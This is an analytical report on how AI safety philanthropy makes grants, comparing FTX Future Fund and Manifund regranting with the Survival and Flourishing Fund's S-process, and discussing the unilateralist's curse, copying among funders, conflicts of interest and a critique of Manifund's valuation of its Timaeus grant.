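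Copying can be as damaging as shared training. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. The majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each voter's own chance of being right. For voters who are right 60% of the time, the limit is one in six. Above that limit, a large group will repeat every mistake the leader makes. Small funders who treat Coefficient's rejection of a project as a reason to reject it could easily exceed the limit.

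Unlike copying, discussion can give judges evidence they lacked. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses the internal records of a large American startup accelerator, which invests in new companies and trains their founders. The records cover more than 7,000 applicants and 18,500 scores, and the same investors judged some applicants alone and others in a group. Groups picked better companies. In the first stage, judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling scored the applicant 8–11% higher than other judges did. This favouritism appeared mainly when people judged alone, and the favourable scores were worse at predicting success.

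That result gives some reason to doubt that closeness to applicants brings useful knowledge. It doesn't refute Hayek, since attending the same school as someone teaches you much less about them than working with them for two years. But a grantmaker may find it hard to tell whether she trusts an applicant because of what she knows or because the applicant resembles her.

### The unilateralist's curse

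When any one of five judges can approve a project, 67% of bad projects get through. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, and harmful actions happen too often. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

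In the model, each of N people estimates an action's true value, V, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If their errors are independent and have cumulative distribution F, the probability that at least one person goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish, or even optimistic on average. The chance rises because one positive estimate is enough for the action to happen, and the highest estimate tends to get further above the true value as the group grows, even though the average gets closer to it.

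One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The people involved can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't, each can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower, and act only if it still looks good. In one example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two people should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 instead of zero, and four people should require 1. If this calculation is impractical, they can defer to an existing institution or a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. They can still disagree with the group as long as they don't act alone.

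The curse also works in reverse. If any one of several people can veto a project, the most pessimistic person decides, and too many good projects are rejected. A foundation that requires many sign-offs has this problem, so centralizing decisions can mean funding fewer bad projects but rejecting more good ones.

People partly adjust their votes to the voting rule. In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke had participants play partners in a venture capital firm who voted on startups. Participants were less willing to vote yes when a single yes would commit the firm. When the real firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson adopted a one-vote rule to increase its investments, its partners also became more cautious. A field with many separate funders may therefore fund fewer bad projects than the formulas predict. But the partners in both cases knew that one yes was enough, while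 a regrantor may not know that four others have already turned a project down.

Telling the regrantor about those four rejections also has a drawback, because she may copy them. One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post that criticises the idea, suggests that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". For grantmakers, this would mean writing down a judgement before seeing anyone else's, then comparing judgements before funding anything risky.

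### When a missed project costs more

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone whom most contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access presumably thought that leaking was wrong, so he would have kept the papers secret if he had followed an imagined vote among them. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also suggest that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it.

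*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* similarly argues that punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people today from acting alone. It concludes that a general rule of conformity would do more harm than good in most areas, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should show what specific harm it would do.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on to the next stage, because later tests exist to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with small chances of extreme harm, weak regulation or new technologies, and that future AI combines all three.

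Investors who look for rare successes often accept the judgement of one enthusiast. *Catching outliers*, by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, found that major venture capital firms let a single partner approve an early-stage investment but required a majority for later ones. The paper explains this with a model in which each partner sees a different aspect of a project, and the best projects excel in some respects but have flaws in others. In this model, letting one "champion" decide is the best rule if a few projects are worth vastly more than the rest, and requiring more agreement is better otherwise.

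Fitzgerald and Ray tested the two rules on the accelerator's scores. Consensus picked better companies on average, but the champion rule's results varied much more, and it may have been better at finding the few exceptional ones.

Some science funders now give each reviewer a "golden ticket", the right to choose one proposal per call for direct funding (Feliciani 2026, *Wildcard in the review panel*). Because reviewers have only one, they have a reason to save it for a proposal they feel strongly about. Denmark's Villum Foundation tried the idea in 2017 and found that a sizable proportion of its winning proposals would have failed under consensus, according to Science|Business. This shows that the tickets changed which projects won, but not whether the new winners were better.

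The comparison with venture capital is limited because an investor can lose only the money invested, while a harmful AI safety project can do damage that far exceeds the value of its grant.

### Facts that would decide between the rules

How many people should have to approve a grant depends mostly on whether its worst likely result is wasted money or harm to other people. If a student receives six months of living costs and produces nothing, the loss is small, so one informed enthusiast should be enough. Research that could speed up AI development, or a public campaign that could backfire, should need approval from several people because the harm may be irreversible.

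Someone has to decide which kind of project each proposal is. A separate group would be better placed to do this than the most enthusiastic grantmaker, because people who overestimate a project's benefits are likely to underestimate its dangers too. The group would screen proposals for serious harm and leave the rest to individual judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel on disputed grants comes close to this, but it cannot block a grant.

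A strict rule also protects people only if a rejected project can't find money elsewhere. If a wealthy donor outside the field would fund a dangerous project anyway, its usual funders may do more good by explaining their objections to the applicant than by silently declining.

Funders could test how independent their judgements are with little effort, by having several of them score the same hundred proposals before discussing them and then comparing the scores. Little overlap between their top choices would suggest either that each funder finds projects the others miss or that their choices depend largely on chance. To tell which, they would have to follow the projects that one funder rejected and another supported. If those projects do about as well as the ones everyone approved, the field has been rejecting too many projects.

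## Regranting: giving individuals their own budgets

Each regrantor can spend a budget without persuading the others, so regranting is the closest AI safety funding comes to a rule that one approval is enough. The FTX Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the first large programme in 2022. Manifund has run smaller ones since 2023. Most regrantors have other jobs in or near the field, so a donor can use what they know without hiring them.

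### How a regrant works

A donor's main decision is whom to trust with a budget. According to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), the fund wanted people with ideas its staff would miss, and it favored people without easy access to money. It began with about 20 regrantors, made later selection partly random, and had more than 100 by April 2022. Manifund wants regrantors with "taste, dealflow, and hustle" (*Who we'd like as regrantors*, 2026), meaning good judgement, a supply of leads and the energy to pursue them. In Manifund's first year, an anonymous donor nominated the five regrantors with the largest budgets and the staff picked the rest.

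Future Fund regrantors had budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Manifund offered budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 in 2023 and $100,000 or more in 2025 (Manifund, 2025). A regrantor finds a project through her own contacts or on Manifund's website, decides how much to give, and recommends the grant to the organisation that holds the money.

That organisation then checks the recommendation. The Future Fund's staff looked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. Manifund checks that a grant is legal and fits its charitable mission. It can veto any grant but promises to "strongly defer" to regrantors. If necessary, the money can reach the recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation.

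Speed matters most when the recipient has another offer. One Future Fund regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work full time on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over joining a law firm. An ordinary Coefficient Giving investigation would probably have taken too long.

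Spending deadlines encourage regrantors to rush. Future Fund budgets expired after six months, although active regrantors could get more. In 2023 Manifund's large regrantors left much of their money unspent until the last weeks of the year, then recommended grants totaling more than the pool held. Manifund had to reject two grants that it would normally have approved, and it concedes that the best opportunities probably did not all appear in December. Letting regrantors carry unspent money into the next year would remove the reason to hurry.

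The two programmes also differed on pay. The Future Fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the payment depended on whether the fund later backed the projects they had started. This gave regrantors a reason to guess which projects the central staff would later like. Manifund's regrantors were volunteers in 2023 because its founder, Austin Chen, suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives.

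### The Future Fund's comparison of three methods

By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, across AI, biosecurity and other causes. It used three funding methods and published figures for each.

| Method | Grants | Total | Average | Grants under $50,000 | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | 110 | 60 ($11M) |
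| Open call | 69 | $26M | $377,000 | 6 | 15 ($5M) |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 3 | 1 ($5M) |

The staff were most excited about regranting. They thought they would not have known about most of the projects otherwise, and that these projects looked about as good as the ones they had funded in other ways. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, not counting the hours regrantors spent.

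The open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases. They had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the field, but most of the applications they liked came from people already in it. A commenter on the update wrote that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to plan a new project, so this result may be due more to the deadline than to the open-call format.

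The fund's staff also estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor. Most of the projects were new to the staff, which, combined with this estimate, suggests that regrantors helped mainly by finding projects, and less by judging them differently. But eleven large grants made up about $23 million of the $31 million, so the 80% figure mostly reflects those grants. It is weak evidence about the 110 small grants, which totaled about $2 million and depended most on personal knowledge.

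More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, about ten weeks after most of them joined, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money. A list of regrantors can therefore overstate how many people are choosing grants.

All of this was the fund's early opinion of its own programme, and its staff planned a more systematic review after September. One commenter pointed out that the fund could later compare the results of different kinds of grantmaker, as economists do with randomly assigned judges, because it had partly randomised who took part. The comparison would have taken several years of follow-up, but FTX went bankrupt in November.

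### What the collapse did to grantees

On November 11, 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day and warned grantees that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD at Cambridge in October with the promise of $158,000 from the fund, but the money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until January 31 to find another source, and he left the next day (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*).

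People who had already received their money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover recent payments for its creditors. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* cites a court examiner's finding that the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Many people with grants below $50,000 also received letters demanding repayment. The deadline for new claims in the American case passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, though a commenter in New Zealand noted that other countries may allow longer.

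Other funders covered only part of the loss. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, paused most new grants for reducing long-term risks while it reconsidered its plans, as it explained in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. It later recommended $753,162 to help stranded individuals change careers.

More than a hundred people had held budgets, but one company funded them all, so they disappeared together. Regranting probably also made the loss harder on grantees, since its small grants often went to individuals who were changing careers and had no reserves or lawyers.

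### Manifund's record from 2023 to 2026

Manifund revived regranting in mid-2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor who had liked the Future Fund's programme. Manifund said it also modelled its programme on Fast Grants, which funded Covid-19 research quickly, and on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants.

In the first year, five regrantors had up to $400,000 each and eleven had about $50,000 each. Those with small budgets were more active, starting 11 grants and contributing to 41 more, while those with large budgets started 5 and contributed to 15. Manifund thinks the well-known experts its donor had chosen were too busy to search for projects. The exception was Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who made nine grants. Because the large budgets went to the busiest people, these figures can't show whether the size of a budget affects how hard someone looks for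 projects.

Thirteen regrantors gave away about $2 million in 2025. In total, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Manifund (2026) bases its argument for more funding on a few early grants.

| Project | Regrants | Earlier funding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside AI models during training | $143,000, from August 2023 | none for research | merged into Resolution in 2026 |
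| Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers | $335,000, August to December 2023 | $2M from two other funders | grew from 8 people to about 40 |
| Neuronpedia, the interpretability tool | $2,500, July 2023 | none | won support from four other funders |
| WMDP, a test of AI models' knowledge of dangerous weapons and hacking | $190,000, January 2024 | not known | became the standard test for methods that remove such knowledge |
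| Rob Long's research on AI consciousness | $7,200, October 2023 | not known | Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2M |

The smallest grants best support the case for regranting. Joel Becker, who now works at Anthropic, learned that Long was unsure whether to ask AI companies for help with his research, and gave him $7,200 to cover five weeks of work that he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A foundation with a 20-hour application would have been unlikely to make such a small grant. Manifund concedes that the Apollo grants are a weaker example, because two larger funders had already found the organisation.

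Manifund has also published a list of grants that fitted the method less well. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, names three:

- $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new test of AI models. The plan was confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that such tests help companies build stronger AI.
- $250,000 to the Center for AI Safety for a new publication. The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, runs the centre.
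- $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group. Richardson feared that it was growing faster than its leaders could manage. The regrantor, Adam Gleave, still defends the grant and points out that SaferAI can't take Coefficient's money.

These three grants totalled $550,000, nearly four times as much as the Timaeus grant and about 18% of everything regrantors gave before the 2025 cycle. Chen stresses that they may still have been good uses of money. He objects that other funders could have made them, so they didn't show what regranting adds. He noticed that all three were large grants from one very busy person to an established organisation.

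The Epoch grant may be a case of the unilateralist's curse. One regrantor approved a project that some of his peers might have thought harmful, and confidentiality kept them from judging it. Manifund usually checks grants for legality and charitable purpose, but that check isn't designed to settle such a dispute. The Future Fund's screening for harm was closer to what is needed. Its staff reported that few recommendations looked harmful, but they thought they might have rejected some good projects out of caution.

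### Where the 2025 money went

Manifund publishes every regrant with the regrantor's name, so anyone can check how scattered the choices are. The 2025 cycle (April 2025 to June 2026) included 146 grants to 88 projects. The median grant was about $6,500, and many covered small expenses such as a student's trip to a conference.

Eight projects received about $1.1 million, or 56% of the total. The largest recipient, Forethought, received $365,000 from five regrantors. It studies how society should handle the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Two regrantors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Joel Becker, together gave about 40% of the money.

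Two or more regrantors backed 25 of the 88 projects. Those 25 received about 65% of the money and include seven of the eight best-funded projects. In a few cases the second regrantor added only a token sum. For example, Gavin Leech gave $97,000 for a film about people gradually losing control to AI, and Chen gave $3,000.

When several regrantors fund the same project, they may have judged it independently or copied one another. Manifund's site makes copying easy because it publishes each regrantor's reasons. Manifund describes how Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money to Timaeus because Hubinger had endorsed it, and counts this as a benefit. Copying does help a new group raise money quickly, but it makes the support of four regrantors much weaker evidence of a project's quality than four independent judgements would be.

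The opposite problem also occurs. Chen remembers regrantors playing a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, where everyone thought the projects were obviously good but hoped someone else would pay for them. Central staff share one budget, so they don't have this reason to wait.

The list of large recipients also suggests some popularity bias. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, received $135,000 from four regrantors, although it is already well known in the field. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo gave $25,000 of this, about half of what he had left, and noted that it was not the kind of project he had meant to fund. Two other regrantors gave the reasonable defence that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders despite being well known. Regrantors can help projects that central staff have overlooked or projects that central staff know about but won't support,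 and in 2025 a good deal of the money seems to have gone to the second kind.

### Is the Timaeus stake worth $7.6 million?

Manifund (2026) claims that its grant to Timaeus alone justifies the whole programme. It reaches this conclusion by treating Timaeus as if it were a startup that had sold shares to its donors.

Donors gave Timaeus $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. Resolution, the organisation Timaeus later joined, received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, which is about 53 times what the donors gave. By that estimate, the regrantors' share is about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million regrantors had given away in total.

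Manifund states two assumptions that let it treat a ratio of donations as a return. It counts all of a year's donations as one funding round, and it assumes that each round sells the same fraction of the project. If that fraction is f, the project is worth $599,700/f in 2023 and $32 million/f in 2026, and f cancels out when the second value is divided by the first.

However, when a startup raises more money, it issues new shares, which shrink earlier investors' stakes. Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If each round sold a fraction f of the company, the 2023 donors would keep (1 − f)³ of their original share. At 20% per round, they would keep about half, and the regrantors' stake would be worth $3.9 million. Under Manifund's analogy, the stake exceeds $5.2 million only if each round sold less than about 12%.

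The result also depends on how much of the Resolution grant counts, and how much of it Timaeus earned.

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | 53× | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | 133× | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27× | $3.8M |
| 20% of the $108M base amount only | 36× | $5.15M |
| Manifund's figures, with 20% sold in each round | 27× | $3.9M |

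Manifund calls 20% conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. That is fair, and several of these choices would favour regranting. But the result ranges from $4 million to $19 million under reasonable assumptions, so it is weak evidence.

More fundamentally, the later grant reflects what Coefficient's staff expected the research to achieve, not what it achieved. A high stock price means that investors expect to get more money back, but a $160 million grant is a cost, and most of the alignment research it pays for hasn't happened yet. If Resolution fails, Coefficient will have lost a great deal of money, and the regrantors' "return" will have contributed to that loss.

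Using Coefficient's approval as the measure also partly conflicts with the purpose of regranting, since donors fund regrantors partly to support work that Coefficient overlooks or undervalues. A regrant to an excellent project that Coefficient never came to approve of would score close to zero.

The calculation doesn't show that regranting picks better projects than other methods either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 in the autumn of 2023. Because Manifund counts the whole year as one round, the fund's S-process gets the same 53-fold return, and its stake would be worth $24 million. The regrantors paid a few months earlier, but the formula doesn't account for that difference.

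The earlier start is the best-supported benefit of the regrants to Timaeus. Jesse Hoogland, its founder, says they let the team start months sooner, and he is "pretty sure" that the public endorsements helped it win later grants. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway. If so, the regrants gave the group a head start but don't account for a quarter of everything it has done since. A head start may still be worth far more than $143,000 if, as Manifund believes, AI is advancing so fast that a few months matter.

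Manifund also chose its example in hindsight. Its staff reviewed the programme and picked the winners, with the AI model Claude helping to rank the grants. They defend this by saying that a few great successes are supposed to justify the spending on everything else. This is a sound way to judge a portfolio, and comparing a 2023 grant with all spending up to 2026 is a little harsh on the programme, since the newest grants have had no time to succeed. But any funder that backs 200 projects will have a best one, so the example doesn't show whether regrantors find more great projects per dollar. To learn that, someone would have to take every early-stage AI safety grant that several funders made in 2023 and have judges rate the results without knowing who funded them.

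The Timaeus grant shows that people close to the work can recognise a promising team before it has an organisation. Hubinger could do so because he had mentored Hoogland.

### Grants to friends, colleagues and oneself

A central funder would treat that relationship as a possible conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy required its grant investigators to disclose professional mentors and mentees whose work might overlap with their grants. Manifund presents the relationship as an advantage, and Richardson calls the Timaeus grant "the sweet spot for regranting". Gleave similarly gave $10,500 for teaching materials to a researcher he had mentored and still worked with.

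Regrantors may fund their own projects, though Manifund says it examines such grants more closely. The clearest case is Hendrycks's $250,000 grant to his own centre. Richardson questioned the grant's usefulness more than its honesty, since a donor who admires Hendrycks's organisation can give to it directly, without a regrantor. Some programmes have had similar rules. *COI policies for grantmakers* quotes one that let people propose funding for friends, coworkers, employees and themselves, and asked only that they disclose the conflict.

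In 2023 Manifund also gave $50,000 budgets each to Chen and Rachel Weinberg, who had recently married. Weinberg was building the website. An anonymous commenter on Manifund's announcement objected that she had no record as a grantmaker. She agreed that nobody else would have hired her as one, but said that making grants had shown her how to improve the site. Other commenters thought $10,000 would have been enough for that. She later made at least one good grant, as one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus.

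Capture may happen more gradually, as grant recipients become grantmakers. Hobbhahn's organisation received Manifund money in 2023, and he was a regrantor in 2025. Manifund's list of desired regrantors for 2026 includes the founders of Timaeus, Eleos and ChinaTalk, a newsletter that was another early success. Manifund argues that good founders know other good founders, which is probably true. But a group that funds its own members and then recruits the successful ones will tend to keep funding the kind of work it already does.

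Regrantors with shared networks hear about many of the same projects, which also limits what they can find. Commenters on the 2023 launch complained that the regrantors came mostly from the San Francisco area, and Manifund's staff agreed.

The two programmes tried opposite remedies. The Future Fund screened for conflicts of interest but kept its regrantors' names secret. Defenders of the secrecy feared that people would flatter regrantors whose names were public, and that someone with a harmful project could look for the one regrantor willing to fund it. Manifund publishes its regrantors' names, the amounts and the reasons for each grant, so outsiders can see questionable ones, although usually after Manifund has approved them. Publication helps only if someone reads the entries, and few people have a reason to read 146 of them.

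A better rule would let the regrantor who knows a project recommend it, but have another regrantor decide whether to fund it. Becker did this in 2023, when he had a conflict of interest over a biosecurity project. He recommended it to Gavriel Kleinwaks, a regrantor who worked in that field, and she wrote up her own reasons for funding it and gave $41,700. The rule would fail if the second regrantor simply trusted the first, so it works best when the second knows enough to disagree.

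### An amateur's first $100,000

Donors often ask why they should trust part-time grantmakers when foundations employ full-time ones. Manifund answers that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. A professional's last grant goes to the weakest project that still meets the foundation's standard, so a part-time grantmaker whose first grant goes to the best project she knows can make the better grant even if she is the worse judge overall.

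This requires that her best project is better than that bar and that the professional hasn't already funded it. The grants to Long and Neuronpedia plausibly met both conditions. The case for Forethought and Lightcone is less clear, because professional funders knew about them, and a regrant there helps only if the professionals were wrong to leave them short of money. Many of the Future Fund's regrantors were also inactive, which suggests that well-chosen people may not have a first $100,000 worth of good ideas ready to fund.

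If the argument is right, donors should expand regranting by adding people, since each regrantor will usually spend her second $100,000 less well than her first. Good regrantors also get harder to add, because the most knowledgeable people tend to join early. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 is a compromise in which 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. The larger budgets make sense if Manifund can tell which regrantors are good, but so far it has judged them largely by whether the projects they funded later won money from bigger funders.

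Giving many people small budgets would be a cheaper way to learn, as long as the money didn't expire and regrantors left well-known organisations to other funders. The Future Fund had a similar rule about organisations in 2022, when it warned regrantors that it was less likely to approve grants to groups that other funders already supported.

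## The S-process: combining several evaluators by algorithm

Regrantors who spend separately can copy one another or wait for someone else to pay. Since 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used the S-process, where the "S" stands for simulation. It also gives several people money to direct, but they all work from the same pool of applications, and an algorithm determines who pays for what. SFF's total is about $145 million over twelve rounds, based on adding the 2025 round to the totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

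### From application to grant

An applicant fills in one form, which also serves as a request for a quick early payment called a Speculation Grant. Winning a Speculation Grant guarantees the application a place in the round.

SFF and the funder invite a group of evaluators, called recommenders. Each must at least skim every application with a guaranteed place, and investigates some more closely. For each application she evaluates, a recommender sets a marginal value function, which gives the value of the next dollar at every level of funding. She might think a research group's first $100,000 would keep its best scientist, the next $200,000 would pay for useful assistants, and anything more would achieve little. Her function would then start high, drop at $100,000 and fall almost to zero at $300,000.

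The algorithm uses these functions to simulate spending. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the algorithm gives a small part of one recommender's budget to the applicant for whom she values the next dollar most, given what that applicant has already received from everyone.

Recommenders then meet, discuss their disagreements and revise their functions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that in the second round of 2023 they chose topics by approval voting, in which each person votes for every topic they think is worth discussing. The functions become final at the end of the last meeting.

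The funder rates recommenders much as they rate projects. For each recommender, he sets a function that gives the value of letting her direct the next dollar, and these functions determine the recommenders' budgets. He can also adjust the final amounts or make grants that the process did not recommend.

### A small example

Suppose three recommenders direct $10,000 each. They value the next dollar to project X at 9, 1 and 1, and the next dollar to project Y at 5, 5 and 5, however much each project has already received. If they take turns, the first recommender gives $10,000 to X and the other two give $20,000 to Y. If the algorithm averaged their ratings instead, X would score about 3.7 and Y would score 5, so Y would get all $30,000. The table adds two variations on the turn-taking rule.

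| Rule | Project X | Project Y |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged ratings | $0 | $30,000 |
| Taking turns, equal budgets | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Taking turns, but the funder gives the first recommender $15,000 and the others $7,500 each | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Taking turns with equal budgets, but the first recommender's rating of X falls by 1 for every $1,000 it receives | $4,000 | $26,000 |

In the last row, the first recommender stops funding X at $4,000, when her rating of it has fallen to 5, and gives her remaining $6,000 to Y. A recommender can therefore favour a project without wanting to give it her whole budget.

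Taking turns fits the Survival and Flourishing Fund's stated aim of generally favouring projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that excite everyone. This is close to a rule that one approval is enough, except that an excited Recommender can commit only the money the funder lets her direct.

That limit makes a mistake smaller but doesn't prevent it. In 2025 the process recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, although at least two recommenders publicly objected to the grant. Recommenders can publish their objections and try to persuade the others or the funder, but they can't veto a grant.

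Taking turns also rewards a recommender for hiding her support for popular projects. Suppose all three recommenders think project P is the best use of the first $10,000, and P needs no more than that. If they are honest, each pays a third, and the first recommender has about $6,700 left for her own favourite. If she pretends to dislike P, the other two pay for it and she has the full $10,000 left. Manifund's regrantors faced the same temptation in their "game of chicken" over Timaeus. Discussion should discourage this, since a recommender would have to defend a low rating to people who know the project. A funder who noticed could also give her less money to allocate.

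### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025. Six were on the Main Track, which had a broad remit. Three were on the Freedom Track, for work that protects liberty and prevents concentrations of power, and three were on the Fairness Track, for work that uses AI to help people with little power. All twelve could evaluate any eligible application.

The round produced $34.33 million in recommended grants, although SFF had expected $10–20 million. Every round since late 2022 has exceeded its estimate. A plausible reason is that value functions can extend beyond the planned budget, so the funder can see what another million dollars would buy before deciding whether to give it.

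| Source of recommendation | People | Expected | Recommended | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic mean | none | not given | $3.58M | not applicable |

The average Freedom recommender directed almost eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender. Because the funder's ratings of the recommenders determine their budgets, the most likely explanation is that Tallinn thought the Freedom recommenders would use extra money better.

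The last row shows a simulated thirteenth recommender, whose value functions are an equally weighted average of the other twelve recommenders'. In effect, the fund used the averaging rule from the example to allocate about a tenth of the money, and real people took turns allocating the rest.

The synthetic recommender's choices appear to match the pattern in the example. Its largest recommendation was $676,000 for FAR.AI, to which the three tracks together gave $243,000. It recommended nothing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The Freedom Track alone gave MIRI more than $1.5 million.

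### How far the tracks disagreed

SFF publishes each track's contribution to each grant, which gives outsiders a rare view of disagreement among grantmakers. Of the 88 grants, 33 had support from only one of the three tracks. Most of those were small, and together they made up 16% of the money.

The Main and Freedom Tracks both contributed to 46 grants but often gave very different amounts. If we count only the smaller of the two contributions to each project, the tracks overlapped on $4.5 million, less than a third of what either track recommended.

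| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS, which trains AI safety researchers from other fields | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
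| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

Budgets, rather than disagreement about quality, explain much of the Fairness column, since three people with $1.8 million between them could not support many large grants. The Main and Freedom Tracks recommended similar totals, so budgets don't explain the differences between them. MIRI, for example, received 11% of the Freedom Track's money and 0.3% of the Main Track's.

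The tracks' different mandates explain some of the rest. A biosecurity project such as SecureDNA fits the Main Track's broad remit better than the Freedom Track's search for ways to protect liberty. But recommenders often ignored these boundaries, which SFF says made the distinctions between tracks less meaningful. Applications that asked the Freedom Track to consider them received $11.8 million from all sources combined, so at least $2.2 million of the track's $14 million went to applications that hadn't asked.

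Recusal is another, more ordinary possible explanation for MIRI's figures. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. If they did not evaluate it, the $46,000 reflects only the views of the other four and leaves out MIRI's strongest supporters on that track.

The algorithm can also exaggerate disagreement. Where a recommender's next dollar goes depends on how much each project has already received, so a track may give little to a project it likes because another track has paid for most of it. For example, the Freedom Track's $26,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure might mean either that its recommenders had doubts or that the Main Track's $1.2 million had met the need. The recommenders' original value functions would show which. SFF lets recommenders publish both the initial and final versions of their value functions, and comparing the two would also show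 how much discussion brought recommenders closer to agreement.

Even after these allowances, recommenders' judgements probably did differ between the tracks. PIBBSS received about 80 times as much from the Freedom Track as from the Main Track, and neither the tracks' budgets nor their stated aims obviously explain the gap. As in the Volkswagen trial, the figures can't show which group chose better, but an applicant's result seems to have depended heavily on who happened to be a recommender that year.

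### Speculation Grants

A full round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a group that needs to pay salaries. Speculation Grants provide money sooner. Tallinn or an SFF adviser gives budgets to trusted individuals, called speculators, who approve requests throughout the year. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. SFF later subtracts the grant from whatever the round recommends. If the round recommends less than the grant, the grantee keeps the difference.

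The round then repays speculators' budgets, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Speculators who back good projects early therefore have more to spend later. But the recommenders judge which projects are good, so repayment also rewards speculators for predicting the recommenders' tastes, much as the FTX Future Fund's bonuses rewarded regrantors for predicting its staff's tastes.

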